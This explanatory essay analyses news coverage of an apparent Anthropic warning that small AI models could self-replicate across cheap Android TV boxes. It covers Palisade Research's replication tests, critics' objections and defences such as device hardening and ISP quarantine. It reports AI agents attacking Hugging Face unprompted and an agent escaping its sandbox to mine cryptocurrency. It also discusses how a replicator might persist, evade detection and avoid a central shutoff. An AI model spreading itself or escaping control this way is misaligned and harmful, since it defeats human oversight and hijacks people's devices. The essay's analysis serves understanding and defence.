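Most of the October coverage described the replicator, whatever word it used. Nolan and Kovacs both wrote of models spreading "on their own", although SecurityWeek illustrated Kovacs's article with an image file named "botnet". Stanciuc described a model that keeps spreading without human help, and mentioned a real botnet only for comparison. The Ars Technica report on Slashdot opened with "self-replicating malware", which may or may not have an operator.

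Satter's article is less clear about who would run these networks. His definition of a botnet includes human operators, but the "AI botnets" in his opening sentence seem to have none. Further down, "a malicious AI agent" joins cheap devices together to run other AI models, which makes an AI the operator. He then quotes Zhou and Freeman saying that there is no central point to shut off. A reader could conclude that criminals would run these networks, that one AI agent would, or that nothing would. Each possibility calls for a different response, because police can arrest a criminal and a company can cut off an agent that runs on its servers.

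The confusion probably comes from a warning that Anthropic's chief executive had given a month earlier, in which the botnet did have an operator.

### Amodei's warning

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. One of his two reasons was an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, without being asked to. The damage was small, but Amodei wrote that a more capable swarm with goals about as far from what its developers intended could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that in 6–12 months such a swarm might be able to take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet", possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

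The passage is a single sentence in an essay about something else. In it, Amodei worries about what a swarm could do if nobody fixes the misalignment first, but he does not explain how the takeover would work. He gave a window of March to September 2027.

News stories focused on Amodei's sentence. Franzen's (2026) *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, published the same day, kept the 6–12 months in the headline but shortened it to "within half a year" in the opening sentence. TechSpot's *Anthropic CEO warns AI botnet swarms could soon take over the internet* (2026) merged the swarm with the botnet, whereas in Amodei's sentence the swarm consists of AI agents and the botnet is what they would use.

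Security specialists objected within three days. Sabin (2026) collected their views for Axios in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*. Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, said taking over the entire internet would be expensive and nearly impossible because it runs on so many different networks and technologies. Dhamani thought it more useful to ask what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch, chief technology officer at the security company Expel, called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and compared it to science fiction, where the author doesn't have to explain how things would work.

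Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, made the most specific objection. He said there is "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet" because an AI swarm needs models and computing power, while an ordinary botnet costs its operator almost nothing to keep going. If the attackers use a commercial model, the company that sells it can watch them and cut them off. If they use an open-weight model, they have to pay for the computing.

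Two of Sabin's interviewees took the danger more seriously. Rahul Madduluri, a co-founder of the security company Doppel, said persistent swarms could already do many billions in damage because they would only need to compromise a few widely used software providers. Jack Nelson, the security chief at the software company Ivanti, said a swarm need not be perfect to be dangerous. Neither defended the claim about the entire internet, and their argument that a much smaller attack would be bad enough is compatible with everything Dhamani said.

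Notch's complaint was fair, given how little Amodei had explained. Satter wrote that Anthropic's October post "appeared to be the first attempt to articulate how that might happen". The post describes a different kind of attack, though it is natural to connect two warnings from one company. Amodei worried about swarms more capable than OpenAI's agents, and models that strong need data-center hardware. Zhou and Freeman wrote about models of 30 billion parameters or fewer, which would run on the hijacked devices themselves. They present their work as a test of a "longstanding concern" about autonomous replication.

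The post does help explain the word "persistent" in Amodei's sentence, since a replicator spread across devices in people's homes would be hard to remove. But Guan and colleagues had already reported that their worm left "no single point of control" for defenders to take offline, in a passage that Clark quoted in August.

### Kimwolf and the forty chips

The TV-box experiment seems to counter Lee's argument about cost. If a model can run on the devices it hijacks, their owners pay for the hardware and electricity, and the limit Lee describes no longer applies. How much that helps an attacker depends on how much computing power the devices have.

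Stanciuc reports Anthropic's estimate that a botnet the size of Kimwolf would have about as much computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which many AI companies bought in bulk from 2023. Kimwolf is a real botnet that infected over two million devices, mostly off-brand Android TV boxes like the ones the researchers bought. That is 50,000 devices per chip. Forty H100s fit in five ordinary AI servers, and large data centers have tens of thousands of such chips or more. Two million TV boxes at $55 each would cost $110 million.

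The experiment with fifteen boxes allows a rough check. Two million boxes would make about 133,000 groups of fifteen, and if each group produced 0.39 tokens a second, the whole network would produce about 52,000 tokens a second, or 1,300 for each of the 40 chips. An H100 serving many users at once can produce that many with a model of this kind, and probably many more, so the estimate does not seem to understate the botnet's capacity.

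In practice the network would be less useful than 40 chips, because it would amount to 133,000 separate models, each as slow as the one on the researchers' boxes. That might suit a job that divides into many small independent pieces, but it would be far too slow for one long chain of reasoning. The researchers' boxes were also on one local network, whereas hijacked boxes would mostly be in different homes and would have to pass their partial results over the internet for every token.

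The stolen computing power is not worth much to a human criminal, since anyone with a credit card can rent a few servers. It would matter far more to a replicator with no money and no account, because it would provide hardware that no company could switch off. Lee was right about the swarms Amodei had in mind. A small replicator could escape control, but only by running on very weak hardware.

The comparison with H100s measures how much computation a network could do, but it is a poor guide to the harm the network could cause. Flooding a website with traffic requires many internet connections, which two million devices would provide whether or not they could run a language model. A replicator the size of Kimwolf could presumably do the same kinds of damage as Kimwolf if its instructions led it to.

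### "Spreading quickly" or doubling in days

Satter opens by saying that Anthropic had raised the possibility of AI botnets "spreading quickly". Zhou and Freeman say in their opening paragraph that a replicator "may be slow (with a doubling time of days)". The shorter Reuters story that the radio station 93.3 The Drive and other outlets ran a day earlier also described the spread as slow.

The doubling time is how long the number of infected devices takes to double. Starting from one device, there are 1,024 after 10 doublings and 2,097,152 after 21, which is about the size of Kimwolf. If nothing slows the growth, reaching that size takes 21 times the doubling time.

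| Doubling time | From 1 device to about 1,000 | From 1 device to about 2 million | From 1,000 devices to about 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 days | 21 days | 11 days |
| 3 days | 30 days | 63 days | 33 days |
| 7 days | 70 days | 147 days | 77 days |

The top row is faster than Anthropic's description, which uses the plural "days." Even so, a replicator that doubled every three days would go from one device to two million in nine weeks, which is quick by most people's standards. This is the best argument for Satter's wording. Most of the growth would come at the end, with about 16,000 devices after six weeks and two million three weeks later. As the last column shows, someone who bought access to 1,000 devices from a botnet operator could skip almost half the wait.

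But the table assumes that nothing goes wrong. If every infected device made one successful copy a day, the fastest pace in the researchers' estimate, the total would double daily. If each device instead made one attempt a day and one attempt in ten succeeded, the total would grow by 10% a day and double in about 7.3 days, so the bottom row would apply. The one-in-ten rate is invented, but it is not especially pessimistic for a program that has to break into strangers' devices.

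If 5% of infected devices drop out each day because owners unplug, restart or update them, net growth falls to 5% a day, the doubling time rises to about 14 days, and reaching two million devices takes roughly ten months. If 10% drop out each day, the network never grows. A fast worm can outgrow these losses, but a slow one gains devices only about as quickly as it loses them, so small changes in how people look after their devices could decide whether it spreads.

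Other factors would slow growth further. The number of vulnerable devices is limited, and once a replicator has half of them, half of its attempts reach machines it already controls. Older malware will have taken over some of the easiest targets. A larger network is also easier to notice, and internet providers might start to cut off infected customers. Real growth would almost certainly fall short of the table's figures, perhaps far short.

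The slowness comes mainly from the hardware. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* covers a test by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities. In the test, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, small by Anthropic's definition, jumped between servers in the United States, Canada, Finland and India. It worked out each attack for itself, left a working copy in every country, and took about 50 minutes per successful jump. If every copy had kept making new ones at that pace, 21 doublings would have taken 17.5 hours. No such supply of open servers exists, so the figure only measures how much time the cheap devices add.

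A replicator could save time by using a smaller model. Saxton got about 13 tokens a second from a 1-billion-parameter model on a single household board, more than 30 times the speed of Anthropic's fifteen boxes. But the same model tried to switch on a light that did not exist. Saxton's 4-billion-parameter version needed about 3.6 GB of memory, and the board had only 3 GB to spare. Models that run quickly on these devices are currently much too weak to break into other devices and install themselves.

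### Breaking into data centers

Satter also wrote that AI botnets might break into data centers "to turbocharge their growth". The post supports part of this claim, although the research's title says that models may not need a data center. Zhou and Freeman call data-center GPUs "a clear, high-value target" for an AI worm, but add that such expensive hardware isn't strictly necessary.

The Kimwolf figures show why the target would be so valuable. Anthropic estimates that one captured server with eight H100s would add as much computing power as 400,000 TV boxes. A replicator that had spent months spreading through homes could double its computing power overnight by capturing five such servers, and its copies there would run far faster than those on the boxes. "Spreading quickly" would then be a reasonable description, at least while the replicator kept the servers.

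A replicator would have difficulty keeping control of data center machines, because data centers have staff, monitoring and an owner who can cut the power and is likely to notice someone else using expensive chips. The TV boxes offer very little computing power, but hardly anyone is watching them. A replicator might use the boxes to survive and data centers to grow. None of the experiments tested that combination, and breaking into a well-defended data center is much harder than what GLM-5.2 did, which was on machines that required no password.

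## What insurers, crypto readers and device owners were told

The opening of Zhou and Freeman's post is about what AI models can do and does not mention insurance or cryptocurrency, so specialist outlets had to work out what the warning meant for their own readers. Some editors added their own angle, and others ran the general story.

### Insurance

The first eleven paragraphs of Satter's article in Insurance Journal cover botnets, Amodei's earlier warning and the test results, but do not mention insurance policies, premiums or claims. The text probably came from Reuters, which would explain the omission, because wire reporters write for every kind of client.

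In Insurance Business, Sellers filed the story under cyber insurance, with a summary offering "what insurers need to know", and paired the warning with Apple's launch of a home hub. Both stories concern connected homes but have little else in common. The researchers' TV boxes and emulated devices ran Android, and the only Apple product in accounts of the research is a Mac. A hub from Apple, which updates its products for years, is also very different from a $55 box from an obscure brand.

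No insurer, broker or reinsurer (a company that insures insurers) seems to have responded to the warning by name, so there is no industry position to report on whether existing policies would cover damage caused by an AI worm.

Other stories in Insurance Business made more specific points about AI losses. Three weeks before the warning, *What the Gemini and Claude hacking incidents mean for cyber insurers* (Recamara, 2026) cited an industry report on what insurers might have to pay out because of AI agents. Most of those potential payouts were under policies not designed for autonomous systems.

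*Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026), published two weeks after the warning, reported on the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing. Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause losses greater than the total that insurers are able and willing to cover. It also disclosed that it had promised to cover some other parties' losses without limit, and that its insurance had not fully paid for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

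Anthropic's prospectus refers to uninsurable AI catastrophes in general, not specifically to the AI worm in the October warning. Companies list remote dangers in prospectuses because investors can sue over omitted risks, so the disclosure is weak evidence that such a catastrophe is likely. The copyright settlement is more informative for an insurer because that loss actually happened.

### Cryptocurrency

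Zoltan Vardai covered the warning for Cointelegraph under a headline about "AI worms". The article used a comparison to a virus that would have suited any general news site, and it gave crypto owners no particular reason to worry.

The warning has less to do with cryptocurrency than some older ideas about self-replicating AI, in which an AI has to pay for the servers it runs on. Cryptocurrency is convenient for this because nobody needs a bank's approval to open a wallet. Zhou and Freeman's replicator would take over other people's hardware instead, so it could run without money.

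Criminals have mined cryptocurrency on hijacked devices for years without a language model, which would only compete with the mining software for a weak processor. People don't usually keep their coins on a TV box, so the bigger concern is the phone or computer that holds the wallet and shares a home network with the box. Crypto owners therefore need much the same advice as everyone else.

Fortune's coverage had a more direct connection to crypto than Cointelegraph's headline did. Nolan's Fortune article links to the magazine's 24 September report about rogue OpenAI agents hacking websites and, judging by the report's web address, a crypto exchange. Nolan cites it as an example of concern about the largest models before turning to small ones.

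### Whose devices are at risk

Consumer outlets addressed readers directly. CBS News ran its story in MoneyWatch, its personal finance section. The first sentence mentions worms in "your 'smart' home devices", and the second adds vacuum cleaners to the targets. The summary of Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices* describes AI copying itself "across your smart fridge". Landymore's summary in Futurism describes worms taking over "your smart home networks".

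A reader could conclude from the word "your" that every connected home runs about the same risk. The outlets had some excuse, since Zhou and Freeman mention smart ovens in their first sentence. But the model that the researchers ran on TV boxes takes up 13 GB. Holding it would take 26 kitchen appliances with half a gigabyte of spare memory each, a generous figure for many of them. A worm could still use a fridge as a stepping stone, as it did with the weaker devices in the academic experiment by Guan and colleagues, but the model would have to run on something else.

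Owners of off-brand Android TV boxes have the most reason to pay attention. Most of the devices in the Kimwolf botnet were these boxes. Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) describes a larger network, with more than 10 million devices, all running the open-source version of Android without Google's security protections.

Many owners may not realize they have such a device, because they bought it through a familiar retailer. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, reported that third-party sellers offer these boxes on Amazon, Best Buy, Newegg and Walmart. The boxes often come with software that turns the owner's internet connection into a "residential proxy", which lets paying customers browse the web as if from the owner's home.

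A hijacked box's internet connection is worth far more to a criminal than its processor. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the 40 that Anthropic equated with a botnet of two million boxes would cost $1,920 a day, or about a tenth of a cent per box. A box that draws 5 watts around the clock uses about 2 cents of electricity a day. The owner would hardly notice either sum. Fraud committed by strangers over the owner's connection is a more serious problem, and it already happens without AI.

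### Advice to owners

Two days after the warning, the security company Malwarebytes published one of the more useful articles for owners, *AI worms could spread across your smart devices, Anthropic warns* (Arntz, 2026). Arntz wrote that the researchers had not shown a small model spreading and running independently on household devices. He recommended keeping software and firmware up to date, buying from reputable vendors that provide security fixes, and avoiding unofficial app stores that offer free streaming.

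None of this is specific to AI, and Arntz presented it as a way to make things harder for "any attacker". Kaspersky's *Is your TV box renting out your network?*, which is about ordinary botnets, gives much the same advice in more detail. Kaspersky recommends boxes certified for Google Play Protect, Android's malware scanner, or supplied directly by a telephone or internet company. It also tells owners to remove apps they did not install and to put smart devices on a separate Wi-Fi network from their phones and computers.

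Following ordinary advice makes sense while AI worms exist only in laboratories. But Guan and colleagues' worm exploited newly published flaws, and if worms like it became common, owners would have less time to install each fix.

But some boxes are infected before their owners open the package. Google found that the BadBox criminals had used preinstalled malware. An owner can't count on an update from the manufacturer to remove such malware, and a strong password does nothing about it. The advice about vendors matters most here, provided that readers understand "vendor" to mean the company that makes the box, not the shop that sells it. Someone who already owns a suspicious box should probably unplug it.

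A separate network makes it harder for an infected TV box to reach the family computer. A router doesn't always keep attackers away from the devices behind it, though many people assume it does. Krebs on Security described malware that went through residential proxies into the home networks behind them and then infected other devices there. An infected box on a separate network can still run a model or attack strangers over the internet, so this step protects the owner more than anyone else.

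Anthropic's simplified test relied on an open debug port, so one precaution is to turn off debugging access. Hardly anyone needs it on a television, and owners of many Android devices can disable it in the developer settings.

### Hardening the devices

The defenses Anthropic's researchers proposed depend mostly on companies. Hardening systems means shipping devices with debugging turned off and a different password on each one, then fixing flaws for as long as people use the devices.

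Large manufacturers can harden their devices, and many already do. The makers of off-brand boxes have little reason to, because their customers choose on price and may not know who made the box. The devices that most need hardening would therefore probably get it last, unless retailers stopped selling them.

Google's response to BadBox shows what a large company can do about devices it does not control. Google investigated the botnet with the security companies HUMAN Security and Trend Micro, updated Play Protect, and sued the people behind the botnet in a New York federal court in July 2025, fifteen months before Anthropic's warning. A lawsuit would do less against a replicator, because Google could at most sue whoever released it, and winning would not remove any copies.

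### Spotting and quarantining infected homes

Internet providers would do most of the work in the other two proposals that Stanciuc reports, which are to spot large transfers and to quarantine infected customers by restricting their connections until somebody has cleaned up the device.

An internet provider could plausibly spot the transfers because they would take so long. At an upload speed of 20 megabits a second, sending a 4 GB model to another home takes about 27 minutes, and a 13 GB model takes nearly an hour and a half. The provider can see how much data a household sends and where it goes, even when encryption hides the contents. It would need to check the destination as well as the size, because people also upload backups and security camera footage, but those mostly go to a company's servers rather than to a TV box in another home.

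A replicator could avoid these transfers by downloading its weights again from a public site, which would look to the provider like someone downloading a film. But it would then depend on the site, whose staff could notice thousands of TV boxes requesting the same model and block them. That would give defenders something close to the central shutoff point that the replicator is supposed to lack, though an imperfect one, because popular open models are available in many places.

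Arntz says sustained communication between devices could also be a giveaway. If boxes in different homes shared one model, they would have to stay connected for hours or days, and their traffic would pass through the providers' networks.

Quarantine could stop the spread if providers acted quickly enough, and the slow doubling time gives them longer to act. In a network that doubles every three days, each infected device makes a new copy about every 4.3 days on average (three divided by the natural logarithm of 2). If providers cut off infected devices sooner than that on average, each device would make fewer than one copy on average and the network would shrink. With a doubling time of a week, they would have about ten days.

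This works only if most providers take part. If those serving half of the vulnerable homes caught every infection immediately and the rest did nothing, half of all new copies would disappear at once, but the others would keep spreading. The doubling time would rise from three days to six, so growing from one device to two million would take about four months instead of two, which would be a useful delay.

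Providers also have reasons not to quarantine devices. A provider normally sees one connection per household, so quarantining a TV box can cut off a family's work, school and phone calls. The provider also has to pay staff to explain the problem to angry customers, some of whom will leave, while much of the benefit goes to people who use other providers. Quarantine is still plausible, because some providers already restrict customers whose devices send spam or attack traffic. If a replicator took days to double, the provider would have time to phone the customer first and ask them to unplug the box.

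## The skeptics' arguments and the replies to them

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, saw "no agency" in Anthropic's experiments. In a post on X that Nolan quoted in Fortune, he noted that the researchers' software had launched the models with instructions to spread and that the target machines required no login. Even with those advantages, he wrote, the experiment "failed to demonstrate the headline". The Dispute Index names the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv as another critic who thought the tests were too simplified to show self-replication.

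These complaints are easier to judge when separated into four questions: whether a model can replicate when told to, whether it would do so unasked, whether it could break into real devices, and whether the rate at which small models are improving supports the end-of-year date. A critic can be right about one without settling the others. For example, the missing login is a serious problem for any claim that a model could break into real devices, but it has no bearing on how fast small models are improving.

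### Ability: was it self-replication?

Kurtzer's claim that the experiments showed no self-replication is correct for the simplified test, if "self" means the same model. GLM-5.2 installed a much smaller model on each machine and directed the whole operation from a separate server. Zhou and Freeman disclosed the separate server. The title of their post says AI models "may be capable of self-replicating" already, but the first sentence says only that small models "may be months away" from it. Kurtzer restated the claim more strongly before rejecting it, writing that AI models "can self-replicate" without data centers.

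He was less fair in calling the experiment "engineered to succeed". The smaller open-weight models failed the same test, which they could not have done if the setup guaranteed success. Their failure does support his broader doubt, though, because the warning is about small models, and these could not finish even with access left open. Zhou and Freeman conceded this in their second paragraph. In 2025, Black and colleagues had likewise cautioned that even a model that passed every separate task in RepliBench might not manage the whole sequence.

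The best reply to Kurtzer comes from a study that Anthropic did not run. In May 2026, Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reported tests in which an AI agent had to find and exploit a flaw in a web application, extract login details and start a working model on the hacked machine. The agent also had to install its instructions and harness, the software that lets a model run commands, so that the new copy could attack the next machine.

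Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%. Both installed the weights of Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, rather than their own, much as GLM-5.2 later installed Llama. The 81% rate therefore applies only to the first jump, because the Qwen copy makes the next one and succeeds less often.

The Qwen models did copy themselves. Qwen3.6-27B, which is small by Anthropic's definition, succeeded in 33% of attempts while running on a single A100, a data center processor.

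| | Palisade Research, May 2026 | Anthropic's simplified test, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking in | Through a known type of flaw in a web application | No login required |
| Target machines | Servers with GPUs | Cloud computers emulating Android devices |
| Best published result | Claude Opus 4.6: 81% of attempts | GLM-5.2: all eight machines in four of five trials |
| What the best model installed | Qwen | Llama 3.1 8B |
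| Small models | Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in 33% of attempts | Completed single steps, but not the sequence |

A small model can replicate when told to, at least in a laboratory and on expensive hardware. If Kurtzer meant that models cannot self-replicate at all, Palisade's result contradicts him. But he wrote on X about spreading "without datacenter infrastructure", which nobody has shown. Palisade's small model had the hardware it needed, and people had installed the model that ran on Anthropic's cheap TV boxes.

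### Inclination: launched and told to spread

Kurtzer's points about the launch and the instructions concern whether an AI is inclined to replicate, while the forecast is only about whether it can. *Anthropic’s Self-Replicating AI Warning* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes the first famous worm, a 99-line program that Cornell graduate student Robert Morris released in 1988. It copied itself onto about 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet. Both of Kurtzer's points apply to the worm, since Morris launched it himself and had written it to spread, but it was still able to replicate.

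Some evidence on models' inclinations comes from other sources. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in the summer did so without being asked. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, researchers linked to Alibaba reported in December 2025 that an experimental agent had escaped its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. The podcaster Robert Wiblin reported that METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, concluded in May 2026 that models have the means, motive and opportunity to run small rogue deployments.

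These examples make it harder to dismiss the idea that a model might spread without being asked to, but they are weak evidence about TV boxes. METR studied unreleased models inside the largest AI companies, and none of the three cases involved a small model copying itself from one household device to another. A model that breaks a rule to finish its task may also have no tendency to copy itself.

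### Access: soft targets

Anthropic conceded the objection about the open login most plainly, by calling its score an upper bound. Wright reported that shortcuts like this one led Marco Figueroa to accuse Anthropic of overstating its findings. Figueroa runs Mozilla's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws.

Palisade had faced the same criticism five months earlier. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security (testing systems by attacking them), said Palisade's test environments were "like soft jelly in many cases". According to Futurism, he added that this did not make the research less valuable, but that the outcome might look far less frightening in a company network with "even a medium level of monitoring".

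The details support O'Reilly. Palisade used four classes of flaw, all familiar to security professionals. One was SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form that should accept only ordinary text. Another was broken access control, in which a site fails to check whether a visitor is allowed to see a page. According to the website Live in the Future, a competent administrator would have patched these applications, and the harness approved the agent's commands without human review.

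Anthropic's machines were even easier targets, since the model did not have to exploit anything. O'Reilly's criticism of the other test therefore applies more strongly to the October test.

One reply is that O'Reilly was talking about companies, and homes are different. Hardly anyone monitors a TV box, and Kimwolf's operators got into two million devices, most of them TV boxes, without a language model. This answers the point about monitoring well but the point about access only partly, because what people did with purpose-built malware does not show what a small model could do by itself.

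A better reply is that the model may not need to break in by itself. Someone building an AI worm could include an ordinary program that exploits one known flaw, and leave the installation to the model. Attackers have had such programs for decades, but they lack the part that Anthropic's test measured. The test would then be a fair imitation of the second half of such an attack.

But this hybrid worm would lack much of what was supposed to set an AI worm apart. It could enter only devices with the flaw its author had chosen, and owners or manufacturers could stop it by fixing that flaw, as with older worms. Zhou and Freeman stress that an AI replicator could "figure out unfamiliar devices on its own", but a model that depends on a ready-made exploit can do that only after it has entered the device.

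The objection about soft targets identifies a gap in the evidence, but it doesn't show that real devices are secure. No published test has measured how often a small model can get into the boxes and cameras that people own, and the speed of any outbreak depends heavily on that number. Researchers could measure it without attacking strangers. Anthropic already owned fifteen suitable boxes, and researchers could buy a range of cheap devices, leave the factory settings alone, connect them on an isolated network and let a model try to break in.

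### Size: moving the model and fitting it in

Critics of the Palisade study also argued that large models are too big to move unnoticed. They are right about the very largest models. A model with 5 trillion parameters, compressed to half a byte per parameter, is a 2.5-terabyte file. Sending it takes more than five and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, which is fast for an office, and about eleven and a half days over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second.

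Small models mostly avoid this problem inside a company or a data center. Gemma's 13 GB would take less than two minutes to copy over the office connection, and many companies move files of that size every day.

The objection about size still partly applies in homes, as Zhou and Freeman conceded when they suggested that internet providers look for such transfers. Small models therefore weaken the objection most in the places where Anthropic's scenario does not need them.

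Bordoloi's version of the objection, on the technology site Sify, is that the worm is too big for the devices. Bordoloi mocked the idea that several gigabytes would squeeze into "the tiny chip inside your Android TV". The model would sit in the device's memory, but the objection still holds, because even an 8B model would fill the whole memory of one of the researchers' boxes and leave no room for Android. Bordoloi also lists light bulbs among the threatened devices, and a bulb could not hold even a fraction of such a model.

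Anthropic's answer was to split the model. According to 华尔街见闻, each of the fifteen boxes handled two of the model's layers, the successive stages of calculation that every token passes through. Each box therefore held about 0.9 GB of the model, which is small enough to fit.

However, splitting the model makes it fragile. If one box goes offline, the other fourteen are useless until something replaces it. If each box is online 99% of the time, independently of the others, all fifteen are online together 86% of the time. At 95% each, the figure falls to 46%. 华尔街见闻 describes a network that would be unaffected if someone unplugged a box. That is true of the two million boxes as a whole, but the group that lost its box would stop working. A replicator could keep spare copies of each layer, but each working model would then need more boxes.

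The skeptics are right that model size makes this harder, but it is not impossible, because Anthropic did it. A model small enough for one box is probably too weak to do the job, and a model that might be strong enough needs a group of boxes that stay connected. A much more capable model of 2 or 3 billion parameters would change this, but the forecast covers models of up to 30 billion and gives no date for one that small.

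### Novelty: "less novel than it seems"

Bonifacic wrote in Engadget that the threat is "less novel than it seems", but this doesn't bear on any of the four questions, because an old threat can still be serious. If anything, precedents make a warning more believable, since they show that some parts of the threat already work.

The skeptics are right that self-replicating malware is not new. Morris's worm copied itself in 1988, Mirai did the same on cameras and routers in 2016, and by the summer of 2026 Guan and colleagues had a worm that used a language model to choose its attacks. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described that last worm under the heading "Self-sustaining and self-replicating AI viruses are here", ten weeks before his company warned that self-replicating AI might be months away. The two statements are compatible, because the worm Clark described needed GPUs and the October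 warning was about AI that could replicate without them, but a reader who saw both could understandably be unsure which development was new.

Most headlines were broader than the new parts of Anthropic's work, which were the demonstration on cheap TV boxes, the installations on varied hardware and the notes that helped later runs.

Bordoloi argues from history that an attacker has little reason to make a worm carry gigabytes of model weights, which would make it slower and easier to notice. The first worm infected a tenth of the internet with 99 lines of code, and a caption in the Sify article points out that it "didn't need a brain".

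The usual reply is that a fixed program works only on machines its author understood, while a model can adapt. Adapting helps more when the targets are varied. It helped a lot on the mixed network that Guan and colleagues built. It may help much less on cheap TV boxes if large numbers of them run nearly the same software, since a script that works on one should work on the rest. Bordoloi is probably right that ordinary malware is the better tool for a criminal who only wants two million boxes. The case for a model is stronger when the defenders are also adapting, because someone would have to rewrite an ordinary worm after each fix.

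### Trend: is the date justified?

Kurtzer told people to "stop confusing speculative scenarios with demonstrated capabilities", which several headline writers had done. But a forecast is never a demonstrated capability, so his complaint doesn't settle whether this forecast is sound. That depends on the trend, which isn't affected by the missing login, the instructions to spread or the separate server.

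Live Science quotes one commentator, Casanova-Mazet, as saying of the Palisade study, "What is genuinely new is the trajectory." Casanova-Mazet noted that in 12 months the success rate had risen from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's leading models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's. The test environments were soft for the early models too, so their softness cannot explain the rise. O'Reilly's point about how hard the test was is compatible with Casanova-Mazet's point about how quickly models got better at it.

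Those figures are for the largest models, but Anthropic's date is for small ones, so Palisade's open-weight results are more relevant. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 6–19% of attempts, while Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% with less than a quarter as many parameters. This may be partly because the larger model uses only about 10 billion parameters for each token. Still, a small model outperformed a much larger Qwen model with a slightly earlier version number, which is the kind of progress the forecast depends on.

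A rough calculation using the odds of success (successes divided by failures) can help judge whether this pace is fast enough for December. For Anthropic's leading models on Palisade's test, the odds rose 67-fold in a year, from about 0.06 to 4.3, or about 42% a month. GLM-5.2 succeeded on 34 of 35 machines in the simplified test, which gives odds of 34. Qwen3.5-9B's best rate at setting up inference, 84%, gives odds of about 5, and its rate without notes, 45%, gives odds of 0.8. At 42% a month, closing the gap with GLM-5.2 would take about five months from the higher rate and between ten and eleven from the lower one.

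The calculation mixes different tests and assumes that small models improve as fast as much larger ones did, so it shouldn't be treated as a competing forecast. It does suggest that less than twelve weeks would probably be too short if the 9B model were the best small model in October. Models nearer the limit of 30 billion parameters may already have been well ahead of it, or small models may be improving faster than the leading ones did on Palisade's test. The December date is plausible only if at least one of these is true.

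The trend also depends on companies continuing to publish better small models. The Dispute Index distinguishes replication from self-improvement, since a model does not become more capable by copying itself onto new hardware. If Alibaba or Google stopped releasing the weights of their new models, the line on the researchers' chart would flatten.

Zhou and Freeman had again conceded part of the point by calling the date a rough estimate. The Dispute Index reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, called the post a reminder to watch for capability thresholds, the levels of skill at which a model can suddenly do something it could not do before. That reminder would be sensible even if small models reached GLM-5.2's level in June instead of December.

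### Motive: the marketing charge

Wright reported that Figueroa, in a post on X the day the research appeared, called it "fear mongering driven marketing dressed up as a breakthrough".

The suspicion that such warnings serve as marketing was already common. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026), published in Fortune three days before the warning, argued that talk of extinction can also advertise the technology's power. 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026) reports a discussion among editors at the technology news site TechCrunch in September, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. Kirsten Korosec said that warnings about uncontrollable models can amount to showing off, because nobody fears losing control of a weak one. She did not think the warnings were necessarily planned as marketing, and accepted that many of the people giving them were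 sincerely worried. Sean O'Kane replied that incidents like the attack on Hugging Face suggested that companies did not fully understand what their models were doing, and did not look like polished publicity.

Whether Zhou and Freeman were motivated by fear, ambition or both doesn't change the results. GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in four trials, and the login was missing. An accusation about motive gives readers a reason to check the evidence, and Kurtzer's list of complaints is far more useful for that than Figueroa's sentence.

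The charge of marketing also fits this post badly. The models in the published results came mostly from Google, Alibaba, Meta and Z.ai. The named Claude model, Opus 4.8, was used as an adviser to a smaller model and made no difference. A company that wanted to show off its product would have picked another experiment. A stronger objection is that Anthropic may gain if people come to see open-weight models as dangerous, because those models are free and compete with the ones it sells. That would be a conflict of interest, though there is no evidence that it influenced the work.

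According to Live in the Future, Anthropic dropped self-replication from the thresholds in its safety policy in early 2026, a few months before it warned the public about the same ability. Anthropic may have thought the danger was small, or it may no longer have wanted to be bound by that threshold. Neither explanation suggests that it had been planning a marketing campaign around self-replication.

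Motive does matter in choices that outsiders cannot easily check, such as which models and tests went into the trend line. The remedy is for people with other interests to repeat the work. Palisade published the source code for its tests, so a skeptic with a suitable GPU can rerun them. Palisade isn't neutral either. Its director, Jeffrey Ladish, said in May that "we're rapidly approaching the point" where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. But it doesn't sell AI models, and neither do the University of Toronto and the University of Cambridge, whose researchers helped build a working AI worm before Anthropic mentioned TV boxes.
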